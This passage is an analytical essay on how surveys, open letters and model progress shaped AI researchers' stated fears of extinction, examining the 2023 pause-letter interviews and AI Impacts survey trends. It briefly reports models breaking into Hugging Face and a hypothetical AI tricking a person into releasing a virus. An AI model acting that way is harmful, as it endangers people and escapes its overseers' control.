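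The surveys of AI researchers have themselves become part of the rhetoric. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace notes that the first edition was the world's 16th most discussed paper of 2017. Headlines about the 2023 edition reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, usually without mentioning that 68% of them thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones. Of that 68%, 48% (about a third of all respondents) still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

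### Why researchers signed the pause letter

The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause gathered more than 50,000 signatures within two months, which made it look as if many experts feared extinction. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. They wrote the study for a course and it was not peer-reviewed, but the interviewees approved how it represented them.

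Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a pause, and only a few shared the letter's focus on existential risk. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read all of it.

They signed anyway because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted companies, regulators or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Others had quite different worries:

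- Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, feared propaganda and compared AI companies to engineers who let the public test a new bridge.
- Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, complained of bad engineering and of wealth going to a few huge companies.
- Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision, worried most about weapons.
- James Koppel did fear extinction, and argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

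Vardi told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us". The sample is small, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been more willing to talk, so it can't show what share of all signatories feared extinction. But it does show that signing an urgent text isn't reliable evidence of believing its most alarming claims.

The interviews also suggest that the standing of a letter's signatories can help it win researchers' support without having to change their minds about extinction. Baeza-Yates signed partly because he expected the main signatories to give the letter public impact. Vardi valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

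### The change by 2026

By 2026 AI companies' own employees were expressing alarm, and more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Unlike Barto or Vardi, the signatories work for the companies that a slowdown would affect, and some may have seen models that outsiders haven't. But not every employee of an AI company is a researcher, and the number of signatures doesn't show what proportion of the staff agreed. The 2023 interviews are also a reason not to assume that all the signatories fear extinction.

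Some well-known researchers stated their fears explicitly. Christiano, who had long expected a slow takeoff, now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. The figure sounds like the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, but it is a much stronger claim because the survey question had no deadline and also included a permanent loss of power.

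*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Slowing and stopping are very different demands, and a researcher could support slowing out of concern about fraud or job losses.

Plenty of researchers still dissented. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, disputed that an AI could easily make a deadly virus. He compared the work to assembling Lego without instructions, where one wrong step ruins the model. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project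 answered that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing the virus. But that person would still have to get every laboratory step right. Their dispute depends on how far better planning can make up for the trial and error that biology usually requires.

### What changed their minds?

Selman gives the clearest testimony that technical progress changed researchers' views. His slides describe a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers five years after the 2009 panel, whose members had known about the warnings and had not been persuaded. He attributes the change mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear, which let researchers connect decades of work on planning and reasoning to the real world. However, Selman was giving his own impression of a large field, and the change may also owe something to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the warnings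 from Musk and Hawking, which appeared in the same year.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that nearly all its questions matched those of 2016 and 2022, so the results can be compared. The year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2059. By October 2023 it had moved to 2047, and by December 2024 to 2042. The twelve-year shift in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but also the pause letter and the extinction statement. The new models are the more likely cause, because a warning that AI is dangerous gives researchers little reason to expect machines to outperform people twelve years sooner.

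The rise in concern about extinction is harder to explain. The median estimate doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. In 2024, with three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. People often answer such questions in round numbers, so a few researchers moving from 5% to 10% could have doubled the median. The security incidents of summer 2026 can't explain the rise, because AI Impacts collected the answers about nineteen months earlier.

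Those incidents do seem to have affected the public debate. According to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article, people who expected catastrophe had apparently been losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* during that period, so a very urgent book did not reverse the trend by itself.

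All of these comparisons are also limited because the respondents vary between editions of AI Impacts' survey, so the average can change even if nobody's opinion does. For example, if a field has 1,000 researchers whose average estimate of the risk is 10%, and 500 newcomers join with an average of 25%, the field's average rises to 15%. Some of those newcomers may have chosen the field because of the warnings, so rhetoric could have raised the average without changing any researcher's mind.

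Surveying the same people repeatedly would separate newcomers from people who had changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs an expert panel called LEAP. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's monthly surveys of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. To study how researchers react to rhetoric, the institute would have to report the AI scientists' answers separately and ask what they had read since the last survey.

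Even a good panel's answers can mislead if the organisers summarise them loosely. LEAP asked its panel members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a path close to a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this figure as the probability of that scenario, then corrected the wording after criticism.

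If panel members' estimates of the risk rose after a new model came out, even among those who had read no recent warnings, technical progress would be the best explanation. If estimates rose after an open letter, but only among people who had read it, the letter would be a plausible cause. But worried researchers may be more likely to read such letters, so the organisers should choose at random who receives one. They could send calm and urgent versions, with and without a famous name, to see how much the tone and the name each change researchers' estimates.
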